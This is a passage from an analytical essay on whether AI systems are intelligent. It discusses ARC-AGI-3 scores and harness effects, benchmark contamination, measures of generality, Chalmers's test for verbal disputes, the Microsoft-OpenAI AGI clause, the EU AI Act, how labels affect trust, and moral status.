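up to a cap slightly above 1. The human figure is roughly the median among people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and a system needs 20, it scores 25 per cent, and if it needs 100 it scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more: in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the fifth 5/15. A system that matched people on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 6/15, or 40 per cent. If it took twice as many actions over the same three levels, it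 would score 10 per cent. A very low score can therefore come from a system that makes some progress clumsily as well as from one that makes none.

ARC-AGI-3 scores count only the actions a system takes in the game, not its thinking or anything it learned beforehand. Under Chollet's formula for intelligence, relevant knowledge that a system had at the start lowers its score, so ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of intelligence as he defined it.

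The foundation has published 25 of the games and excludes scores on them from its official leaderboard. It has also released a program that gets 100 per cent on all 25 by replaying recorded human moves. The program is a version of Block's look-up machine small enough to build, and it would be useless on a game it had no recording of. The official scores for commercial models come from 55 games that the public cannot see.

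### From half a per cent to 99.9 per cent

| Date | Model | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official test at launch | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Official test | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

The July score is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and the September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

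Early in the year, Chen and colleagues argued that the best language models were already generally intelligent. But in tests reported in March, those models made almost no progress on games that ordinary people could finish. Since Chen and colleagues treat performance as evidence, they should count this result as evidence against the models' breadth.

The September result contradicted ARC Prize's expectation, before the launch, that machines would need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Brute-force methods still waste actions, but the leading models tend either to miss the rules altogether or to work them out and then play about as efficiently as a person.

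### Why one model has two scores

A harness is the software that shows a model each frame of the game and passes back its moves. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A person playing under these conditions would lose her train of thought after each move and have to rely on a notebook. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

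Memory made more difference to Astra's score than extra reasoning did. In the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With memory, in the Provider Adapter, its lowest score was 96.7 per cent, with reasoning effort set to "none". The runs with memory were also faster overall and cheaper at every level of effort.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is right that people misused the number. The most widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that had played in the Standard harness. But the title goes too far in discounting the model, because preserving a model's reasoning is useful only if the reasoning is good.

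A different kind of harness supplies ability of its own. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an early trial in which researchers designed harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. One harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. Its designers had built in some of their own understanding, which suited only some games. The Provider Adapter helped Astra on nearly all of the 55 hidden games, which would be surprising if it contained strategies written for a few.

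Chollet makes much the same distinction, according to The Decoder. He rules out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use. He was responding to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported GPT-5.6 Sol's results when it kept its reasoning and compacted its history. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

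Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the harsher view that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation rather than general intelligence. The features ARC Prize describes relate to memory, so critics would need to show what else the adapter contributed.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes a trained model from the deployed system built around it. It also distinguishes information in the model's weights from information in the text currently in front of it and in outside stores such as files. Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the two scores belong to two systems that share a model. Whatever lets Astra work out a rule is in the weights, while the harness determines how much of that work is still available at the next move.

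The question "Is Astra intelligent?" is therefore incomplete, although the lower score isn't automatically the true one. A patient who can't form new memories would do badly at a long game, but her doctors wouldn't conclude that she had lost her intelligence. The human participants kept their memories between moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably better for comparing models with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models.

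Astra now uses fewer moves than people, but it costs much more. Its best run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each hidden game. Human participants received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Anyone who defines intelligence as efficiency has to specify which resource they mean, and ARC Prize chose the number of moves.

### Perception and practice

Some of the rise may come from better perception of the grid. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the opening level of one game in several forms. With the grid written out as 4,096 numbers, the model took 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 with a picture and a description of its parts, and 6 when it could also write and run code. People take about 10. Banwait concludes that models plan soundly and fail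 mainly because they misread the scene.

The comparison was a single trial, so it is weak evidence for such a general claim. It does suggest that a poor score can result from how a tester presents a problem, since many people would struggle to play from a list of 4,096 numbers. *ARC-AGI-3* uses the 97.1 per cent result to argue the opposite, that the models must have been able to read the grids all along. But a strategy written by people may have told the model what to look for.

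Banwait also built an agent from a freely available model and a program that finds objects and spatial relations in each frame. On hidden competition games it scored 16.53, compared with 1.21 for the first milestone winner. The program computed the layout perfectly on 23 games not used in its design, but its guesses about what each object was for were right only 6 to 50 per cent of the time, so the agent had to test them by acting. Much of the agent's success is due to Banwait's code, so ARC Prize would not accept the score as a measure of the model.

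Models may have practiced on similar puzzles, which is a more serious problem for anyone inferring general intelligence from the scores. Anthropic did not explain Opus 5's jump, and The Decoder names specially prepared data and reinforcement learning as plausible causes. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on the earlier ARC puzzles, the model's reasoning correctly referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, although the prompt had not given these codes or mentioned ARC. The model had probably seen a good deal of ARC material in training.

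A company could similarly generate thousands of grid games with hidden rules and train a model on them. To make this less useful, the foundation designed the hidden games to differ from the public ones, and each game to differ from the others. A model trained on imitations would still have to discover the rules of every hidden game, so its success would not come from recalling stored answers. But its skill might be limited to small puzzles of this type.

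ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. I think it would be hasty to conclude more than that, and METR's finding that models were much worse at designing useful evaluations is a practical reason for the same caution.

### Errors in the measures

A benchmark can both overstate and understate what models can do. In 2026 OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores. It also found faulty tests in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 problems it audited, and a faulty test can lower a score by rejecting correct code. OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed, so the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. The two kinds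 of error don't cancel out, so a score might rise because a model remembers the problems, or stop rising because faulty tests reject correct code.

Open problems in mathematics avoid one of these faults, because their answers are not yet known and so cannot leak. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a FrontierMath set of 68 open Erdős problems, and AI solved two of them in a run with a fixed budget. That is a low rate, but mathematicians had solved none of them. The result is also evidence of a different ability from the one ARC-AGI-3 measures. OpenAI credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet the same model scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games, a combination that would be very surprising in a person.

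Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found a similar mismatch among earlier models. Models that did better on the first two ARC benchmarks were not reliably the ones that people preferred in blind comparisons or that did best at practical tasks such as extracting names from text. The evidence is a set of charts covering a limited number of models, and it predates ARC-AGI-3. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a puzzle score predicts how well an assistant will do practical tasks.

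They propose measuring generality directly. An average score can hide a great deal, since one system may fail only the hardest tasks and another only the easiest. They therefore plot ψ(h), the share of tasks of difficulty h that a system completes, and define its generality Γ as

Γ = 1 ÷ S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it completes. A system whose successes are scattered across the scale has a large spread S, and so a low generality.

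The formula can rate a weaker system as more general than a stronger one. Suppose one system completes every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and another does the same up to difficulty 4. For such systems, S² is the cube of the limit divided by 12, which gives generalities of about 1.22 and 0.43. The first system scores as nearly three times as general, although the second can do everything it can. The measure describes how predictable a system's failures are, so a buyer would also need to know how much the system can do.

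### Evidence about how models reach their answers

The process view needs evidence that scores alone can't provide. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to judge the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, one of whom worked on that study, say that people and models often reached the same verdict using different criteria. The difference was clearest for controversial sources with mixed or incomplete evidence. People often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgment, mentioning the lack of corroboration or the consequences of a mistake. The models tended to give a confident verdict, even when the material they were given described the evidence as uncertain.

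Different criteria are not necessarily worse, as Block's Martians show, but confidence without evidence is. It is also a failure of performance that a test of final verdicts would miss. Suppose the assistant and a pharmacist agree about 95 of 100 pairs of tablets. For the other five, which involve a new drug, the pharmacist says she doesn't know and the assistant gives a firm answer. A defender of the capability view could also give the assistant credit for declining to answer when it lacks evidence, and would then have no need to look inside it.

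The stated criteria are also only indirect evidence of how a model reached its verdict. A model, like a person, may list reasons but have reached the verdict in some other way.

Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found that models could define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Teachers who set exams can usually assume that a student who explains what a double negative is can also spot one. The result suggests that exams written for people test less than they seem to when a model takes them. However, a tester can observe a model misapplying a concept, so this too is first of all a limit on capability. Both studies date from 2025 and tested models released by then, so a tester would have to repeat them before applying either result to GPT-6 Astra.

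Astra's notes are newer evidence. In one game it wrote entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", a compact code for changes to coloured mechanisms and the order in which to make them. ARC Prize describes these notes as small symbolic models of the game. They are more informative than reasons a model gives afterwards, because in the Standard harness they were all that Astra carried forward from its earlier thinking. If Astra had not relied on them, it would have had to rediscover the rules constantly.

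In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added others for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened. Krakauer and colleagues say a calculator can't adapt a method to a new purpose, and Astra went some way towards doing this. They also want a system to notice when an idea from one problem fits another. These results don't show that, because Astra made a new set of tools for each game.

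Evidence from inside networks is less favourable, though older. Krakauer and colleagues cite researchers at Anthropic who found "massive complexity underlying the model's responses even in relatively simple contexts", which is the opposite of a compact idea. Krakauer's group was more impressed by a study of a type of network used for image processing. The statistical pattern of its learned connections changed in kind at the stage of training where errors on new examples peaked. They count this change as a sign of real reorganisation. The error curve alone would not have persuaded them, because simple statistical methods with no hidden concepts can produce the same shape.

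### An experiment that could separate the views

The ARC-AGI-3 results make it hard to maintain that leading models only retrieve answers they have stored. They leave open whether Astra solves many games with a few ideas or with a great many separate tricks, and the views disagree about how much that matters. An experiment could find out as follows:

1. Designers build pairs of games in a format unlike ARC-AGI-3's, perhaps using sounds, so that nobody is likely to have trained a model on them. Both games in a pair depend on the same idea, such as a force that weakens with distance, but look unrelated.
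2. Some runs play both games in a pair. Others play an unrelated game first. The testers compare how many actions the second game takes.
3. Researchers find the part of the network that represents the idea in the first game, alter it, and see whether the moves in the second game change to match.
4. The system then plays a harder game that combines the idea with something new.

If altering the representation changes play in both games, the system has reused an idea, and Krakauer and colleagues would have much of the evidence they ask for. If it changes play in only one, the system has probably learned each game separately. In that case, someone who treats process as evidence should predict trouble in the harder game, no matter how good the earlier scores were, while someone who relies on past scores should expect the success to continue. The system's play in the harder game would show which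 prediction was better.

The experiment can't settle a disagreement between people who accept all these predictions and differ only over whether the word "intelligence" implies the right process. It tests only Conner's version of the purpose view. The official prompt for ARC-AGI-3 begins by telling the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, so Astra had to discover what counted as winning, but had already been told to try to win. A tester could remove that instruction and see whether the system still explores, chooses a goal and keeps pursuing it when the game changes. If it did, a sceptic could still say that it was copying the players in its training text, so the tester would also have to try situations in which copying them would work badly.

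## Whether the word names one thing, and what depends on using it

Two people may agree about everything such experiments could show and still disagree about whether Astra is intelligent, in which case they may be disagreeing only about a word. The philosopher William James described a similar case in 1907. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if that means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel always faces the tree and therefore him. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about, because they already agree on where the man and the squirrel were.

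Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a dispute verbal when it arises entirely because people disagree about what a word means. His test for such disputes doesn't require anyone to define the word:

1. Bar the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two people still disagree about, and that was part of their original argument.
3. If they find one, they can argue about that instead. If they find none, the dispute was probably verbal.

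Two people arguing about whether a defendant is a murderer will usually also disagree about something they can state without the word "murderer", perhaps whether he held the knife. Two astronomers arguing about whether Pluto is a planet may have no such further disagreement, because they already agree about its size, orbit and neighbours.

The ban has to cover close synonyms too, so nobody may say instead that the assistant is "smart" or "really thinks". The test can also fail when a word has no substitute. If a language had only one moral word, "good", speakers who gave it up could not state a real moral disagreement. Chalmers thinks this is rare in English.

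He doesn't call any question verbal in itself, because the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. The woman's two colleagues could find out which kind they are having by betting on what the assistant will do. Suppose a new sales tax takes effect in January. If both expect the assistant to handle the new invoices equally well, and agree about everything else it will do, they disagree only about the word. If the sceptic alone expects it to keep charging the old rate, their dispute is factual.

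### Taking the word out of the three views

Chalmers also suggests replacing a disputed word with numbered ones. Intelligence<sub>1</sub> could mean broad and strong performance, intelligence<sub>2</sub> performance that comes from the right kind of process, and intelligence<sub>3</sub> understanding or purposes of one's own. Defenders of all three views can accept that the assistant has a good deal of intelligence<sub>1</sub>. Their dispute is about more than the word only if they still disagree about something else.

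Some of the published disagreements then disappear. Chollet can agree with Chen and colleagues about how well the slow chess master plays and how long she took to learn. Unless they disagree about how fast she would pick up another game, they have nothing left to dispute. Block can agree with someone who defines intelligence as performance about what is on the look-up machine's tape, how it finds its replies and who thought of the puns, and it is hard to name anything else about the machine that they would dispute.

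The philosophy paper *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that this charge carries a heavy burden of proof, because it implies that people who choose their words carefully are having a pointless argument. Block might answer that he is describing what deserves admiration in a mind, and his opponent might admire something else. But they could argue about that without the word "intelligence".

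Other disagreements survive the ban:

| Question without the word | Who disagrees | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the system do well at tasks unlike any it trained on? | Chen and colleagues; Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Tests in unfamiliar formats |
| Can people rely on it when conditions change in ways nobody has tested? | People who trust a long record; people who want to look inside | Predictions based on inspection, compared with later failures |
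| Does it reuse a few ideas or apply many separate tricks? | Krakauer and colleagues; people who infer ideas from high scores | Altering part of the network and watching what changes |
| Does it want anything, and does anything matter to it? | Cappelen and Dever; Haugeland and Smith | No agreed test |

Feser and his critics also still have a real disagreement, mostly about whether the human intellect is wholly material. But it doesn't require either side to change its expectations about what the assistant will do next.

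Someone might agree with all this and still insist that only one of the three is really intelligence. Chalmers asks what could depend on the answer. If the question is which meaning English speakers use, a survey can settle it. Turing thought it absurd to decide by opinion poll whether machines think, but once people have agreed about everything else, a poll would be a reasonable way to settle the rest, which suggests that the remaining disagreement is small.

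Chalmers would rather ask what people want a concept to do, and then look for whatever can do it. People use "intelligence" for several purposes when they describe one another. An employer uses it to predict how an applicant will cope with unfamiliar work. A teacher uses it to explain why one pupil finds algebra easy, and almost everyone uses it to give credit. One word can serve all these purposes because the relevant abilities often occur together in people, but in software they may not. The best predictor of how the assistant will handle unfamiliar invoices may be its record on unfamiliar tasks, while its training data may explain its success, and the engineers may deserve some of the credit. Chalmers expects most disputed philosophical terms to cover several useful concepts, and says the same of "gene".

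### Many intelligences and no single scale

Some critics doubt that "intelligence" named a single thing even before anyone applied it to machines. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that there are many intelligences and that they can conflict. Young children explore by trying out unlikely ideas, which takes a lot of time and makes messes. Adults are better at exploiting what they already know to get a particular task done. The habits that make someone good at one tend to make her worse at the other, so increasing a single quantity can't improve both.

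The woman's company would face the same conflict if it let the assistant experiment with its billing. The assistant might discover a better way to chase late payments, but it would also send some strange invoices. The company could ease the conflict by running one copy of the assistant to experiment on old records and another to send the real invoices. Companies already do something similar when they separate research from accounts.

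*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) keeps the word "intelligence" but rejects the idea of a single scale running from simple programs through human beings to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. But they argue that any weighting of all the possible goals and environments would be arbitrary. One formula might score a system's intelligence at 3.56, and another that is about as plausible would give a very different number.

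They also object to using people as the standard. People learn languages easily but are poor at abstract logic and forget much of what they learn. They can't detect electric fields in water or communicate by echolocation, and would do badly if tested on what dolphins can do. Apes are presumably general intelligences too, but nobody proposes measuring AI against them.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel replace the scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as people do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by similar means. AI is the strangest intelligence they know of, because its goals, surroundings and physical make-up are all unlike those of animals. They therefore expect it to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. GPT-5.6 Sol fits this expectation well, since it is much better at mathematics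 than at puzzle games.

One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is the adversarial image, a picture altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program gives an absurd answer. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that the programs were responding consistently to real features that people can't see in the images. Critics took such errors as proof that the programs had never learned what objects such as strawberries were. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

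This is a good defence of the programs against the charge of stupidity, but it doesn't make their errors less dangerous. A car that misreads a stop sign because of a real pattern that people can't see still drives through the junction. The strangeness of the errors is also a practical problem, because people are good at guessing where other people will go wrong but have no such experience with software.

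They conclude that nobody should infer broad ability from one kind of test, or the lack of it from one strange failure. The first claim is sound, but the second needs a limit. Enough failures on the tasks someone cares about must eventually count as evidence against broad ability, and they don't say how many would be enough.

People who reject the scale can still make some comparisons. If one version of the assistant does everything its predecessor did, but better, people can rank the two without choosing weights. The weights matter only when each system is better than the other at something, as when a company compares the assistant with a programmer. How much a single number leaves out also depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated, which researchers can measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as their minds are built differently from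 AI. That seems likely, though skill at the ARC-AGI-3 games looked like such an advantage in March and no longer did in September.

### Measuring generality instead

Dhar and colleagues want researchers to measure generality instead of intelligence. They separate three assumptions that people often make together. Generality is the aim of building systems that do well across many tasks. Stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks can stand for all the others. Realism is the belief that good performance comes from a hidden property called intelligence.

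In one thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains her robot on all three sports, and it plays all three. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and his robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all the sports and doesn't find one, because what improves the robot's handball makes its polo worse.

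The story shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden property, but it doesn't rule out such a property, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the three sports conflict. They also say that the successful robot learns "a representation that transfers flexibly across all tasks", and a realist could reply that this is what she meant by athletic intelligence.

Their basic measure of generality is

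E<sub>G</sub>(M) = 𝔼<sub>t∼Q</sub>[f<sub>M</sub>(t)]

where f<sub>M</sub>(t) is how well model M does on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q says how likely each task is to come up. The formula gives the model's average score, with common tasks counting for more. If 80 per cent of the assistant's work is letters, on which it scores 0.9, and 20 per cent is tax returns, on which it scores 0.1, its generality for this company is 0.74. At an accountancy firm with the proportions reversed, it would be 0.26.

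Somebody has to choose Q, which is the same weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel think has no neutral solution. But a buyer doesn't need a neutral solution, since a company like the woman's knows roughly what work it has and can choose Q to match. The proposal works well for deciding whether to use a system, and less well for announcing that a machine has reached some general level.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that breadth makes results more trustworthy. They extend a result from learning theory to show that training on n tasks instead of one divides the bound on the gap between measured and true performance by about √n. With 25 tasks, the bound would be about a fifth as large. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same range, so the company can't use it to predict what will happen when its work changes.

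Bender, who regards "AI" as a marketing label, would want to know which program somebody was talking about before asking how general it was.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, would describe what the machines do without using the word "intelligence". He suggests the phrase "as if". A model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, and anyone who says it does know the law is making a further inference. He grants that the difference hardly matters for code, because code either runs or doesn't, but it matters much more when a lonely person wants consolation.

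The phrase "as if" is a useful check on careless inferences. But Salvaggio also writes that the models "shuffle" words and cannot offer advice. These descriptions aren't neutral either, and replacing a flattering word with a belittling one doesn't advance the argument. A patient who asked about two drugs and learned that they interact would think she had received advice.

### Why people withdraw the word

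People have often called a task a sign of intelligence until a machine could do it. This is called the AI effect, and a saying attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet. For example, reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems for AI researchers, but most people now regard them as ordinary features of a phone.

One explanation for the changing definition of intelligence is pride. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss a skill as mechanical once a machine acquires it, so that humans remain special. The article also quotes a friend of its writer, who thought most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence.

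The other explanation is that the machine's success showed that the task never required intelligence, and people who had thought it did changed their minds. If so, a visitor from 1995 is a poor authority, because she would have wrongly expected an early chatbot that talked fluently about science to manage an anagram too.

Chess shows how to tell the two apart. Critics deserve more trust if they stated their standard before a machine met it, as Hofstadter did. In 1979 he predicted that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining some 200 million positions a second, and it couldn't hold a conversation. Hofstadter's prediction was wrong, and because a program without general intelligence had won, people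 had good reason to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence in a machine.

The reason for the change should also depend on how the machine succeeded. A critic could object that it searched millions of positions, and that this method is no use for anything else. "It's only a machine" doesn't qualify, because the critic knew that before the match.

Finally, a critic should be able to apply the new standard to people. Someone who says that chess has nothing to do with intelligence has to explain why Kasparov's games still seem to show that he is intelligent. Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence can explain this, because Kasparov couldn't have become so good by examining 200 million positions a second.

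By these standards, critics were mostly justified in no longer calling Deep Blue intelligent. Pride may also have influenced them, but that does not make their argument wrong. Many of them then chose Go as the game that needs a general mind. Go has far too many positions for Deep Blue's method, but AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Having been wrong about both chess and Go, critics should be less confident about the next task they choose.

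People can also lower the standard. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse Chen and colleagues of this, and a company with a product to sell has a motive to do it.

### The AGI clause

Disputes that fail Chalmers's test can still be worth having. Two racing fans may agree about everything a horse can do but still argue about whether it is an athlete, because they disagree about whether it belongs in a hall of fame. Chalmers says words matter when people have attached consequences to them, as in contracts, and mentions the Monty Python sketch in which a man who has paid for an argument complains that he is getting only contradiction.

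Microsoft and OpenAI had a much more expensive problem of this kind. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reconstructs how it developed from public statements and press reports:

| Date | What would count as AGI, or who would decide | What the companies had agreed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner |
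| 2023, reported in December 2024 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights would end at AGI |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI | Several rights and payments would end at AGI |
| April 2026 | No test in the published terms | Payments would continue whatever OpenAI's technology did |

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025), and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early. The worry was reasonable, because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI and Microsoft from denying it, whatever the systems could do.

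With the reported profit test, the companies in effect replaced the word with a sum of money and so avoided having to define it. Profit is much easier to measure than intelligence, but a system could earn $100 billion by being very good at advertising, and a brilliant one could lose money.

According to Microsoft (2025), several terms of its agreement with OpenAI still depended on the word "AGI" after October. Until AGI, Microsoft would have exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and only its Azure cloud service would offer OpenAI's programming interface. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

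The panel never had to give a verdict. If it had, its members would have had to choose between a standard like Chen and colleagues' and one like their critics', while two of the world's richest companies waited for the decision.

In April 2026 the companies replaced the word with dates. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison took the quoted phrase to mean that the clause had been removed, and The Decoder also reported its removal.

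When OpenAI launched Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to "the AGI era" but called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a report cited in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "at best" a very poorly defined term and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

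Brockman's claim is weak evidence about Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither he nor Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who made a similar claim, specified a definition or a test. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* adds that OpenAI has a test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations, GDPval, but published no result from it for Astra at the launch. The newsletter acknowledges that this omission doesn't show Astra would have done badly. But a GDPval result would have been the most relevant one to the charter's definition, which is still in force. Now that no payment depends on the word, OpenAI can use it without having to satisfy anyone.

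### A law that manages without intelligence

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after people start using it, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The definition doesn't use the word "intelligence" or require anyone to show that the system understands anything.

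Legislators wanted to leave out programs that only follow rules written by people, so the definition would probably exclude ELIZA, but it clearly covers the woman's assistant. Most of a company's duties then depend on what it uses the system for. A company can face much stricter duties for a crude program that ranks job applicants than for a sophisticated one that corrects spelling.

The Act has separate rules for "general-purpose" models that are close to what Dhar and colleagues recommend. These rules cover models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. That figure is a rough substitute for capability, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with less computing, but an official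 can check it.

A company that wants to avoid the Act may still argue over words, for example by claiming that its program doesn't "infer" anything. But a lawyer can argue about inference by describing how the program gets its outputs, which is easier than establishing whether it has a mind.

### Whether the label changes trust

Salvaggio's main worry is that people who hear "intelligent" will trust a system with tasks it isn't suited to. He did not test this experimentally, but some experimental evidence supports part of his argument. In two studies published in 2022, with about a thousand participants in all, Markus Langer and colleagues referred to an automated decision-making system by different terms, such as "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The choice of term could change how complex people thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how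 much they trusted it.

These studies were done before chatbots were familiar, and they measured what people said about systems described to them. People who use an assistant every day may pay less attention to its label than to whether its recent answers were right. The studies also compared whole terms, so they can't show what the word "intelligent" adds by itself.

A better experiment would give everyone the same assistant, but tell a randomly chosen half that it was "an intelligent adviser" and the other half that it was "a text-prediction program". Some of its answers about tablets would be wrong. The researchers would count how often each group followed wrong answers and ignored right ones. If the first group followed more wrong answers, that would be evidence for Salvaggio's view. If the second group ignored more right ones, the "text-prediction program" label would have a drawback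 too, because a patient who ignores a correct warning can be hurt as badly as one who follows a bad recommendation.

### Moral status

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. Kicking a football may annoy its owner, but it doesn't wrong the football. Many philosophers hold that moral status depends on sentience, the capacity for feelings such as pain and pleasure. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1789 that the question about animals was "Can they suffer?" rather than whether they could reason or talk.

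On this view, capability alone doesn't determine how much something matters morally. A newborn baby can do almost none of the things the assistant can do, but people are right to care far more about the baby. British law has followed the same principle. In 2022 Parliament extended its recognition of animal sentience to octopuses and crabs after a review of the evidence that they can feel, without requiring them to be good at solving puzzles.

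Some philosophers think that rationality matters as well, or instead. But they usually mean something like the ability to reflect on one's reasons and set one's own ends, which is closer to the purpose view than to what a benchmark measures. Even for them, showing that a system is very capable would not be enough on its own.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain why the question is harder for machines. If intelligence matters morally in itself, a strange intelligence may deserve consideration even though it is nothing like a person. But people may value intelligence mainly because, in animals, it tends to accompany sentience or membership of a community. An octopus that solves a puzzle also has a nervous system and a body it can injure, so its cleverness is at least a hint that it can feel. In a machine that connection may not hold, and a machine trained on human writing could describe pain very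 well whether or not it felt any.

Anyone who wants to know whether people owe the assistant something should therefore look for evidence that it can feel, rather than another gold medal in mathematics. The assistant may come to outperform the woman's doctor at everything and still be owed nothing, but she would owe something to a much less capable machine if it could suffer.
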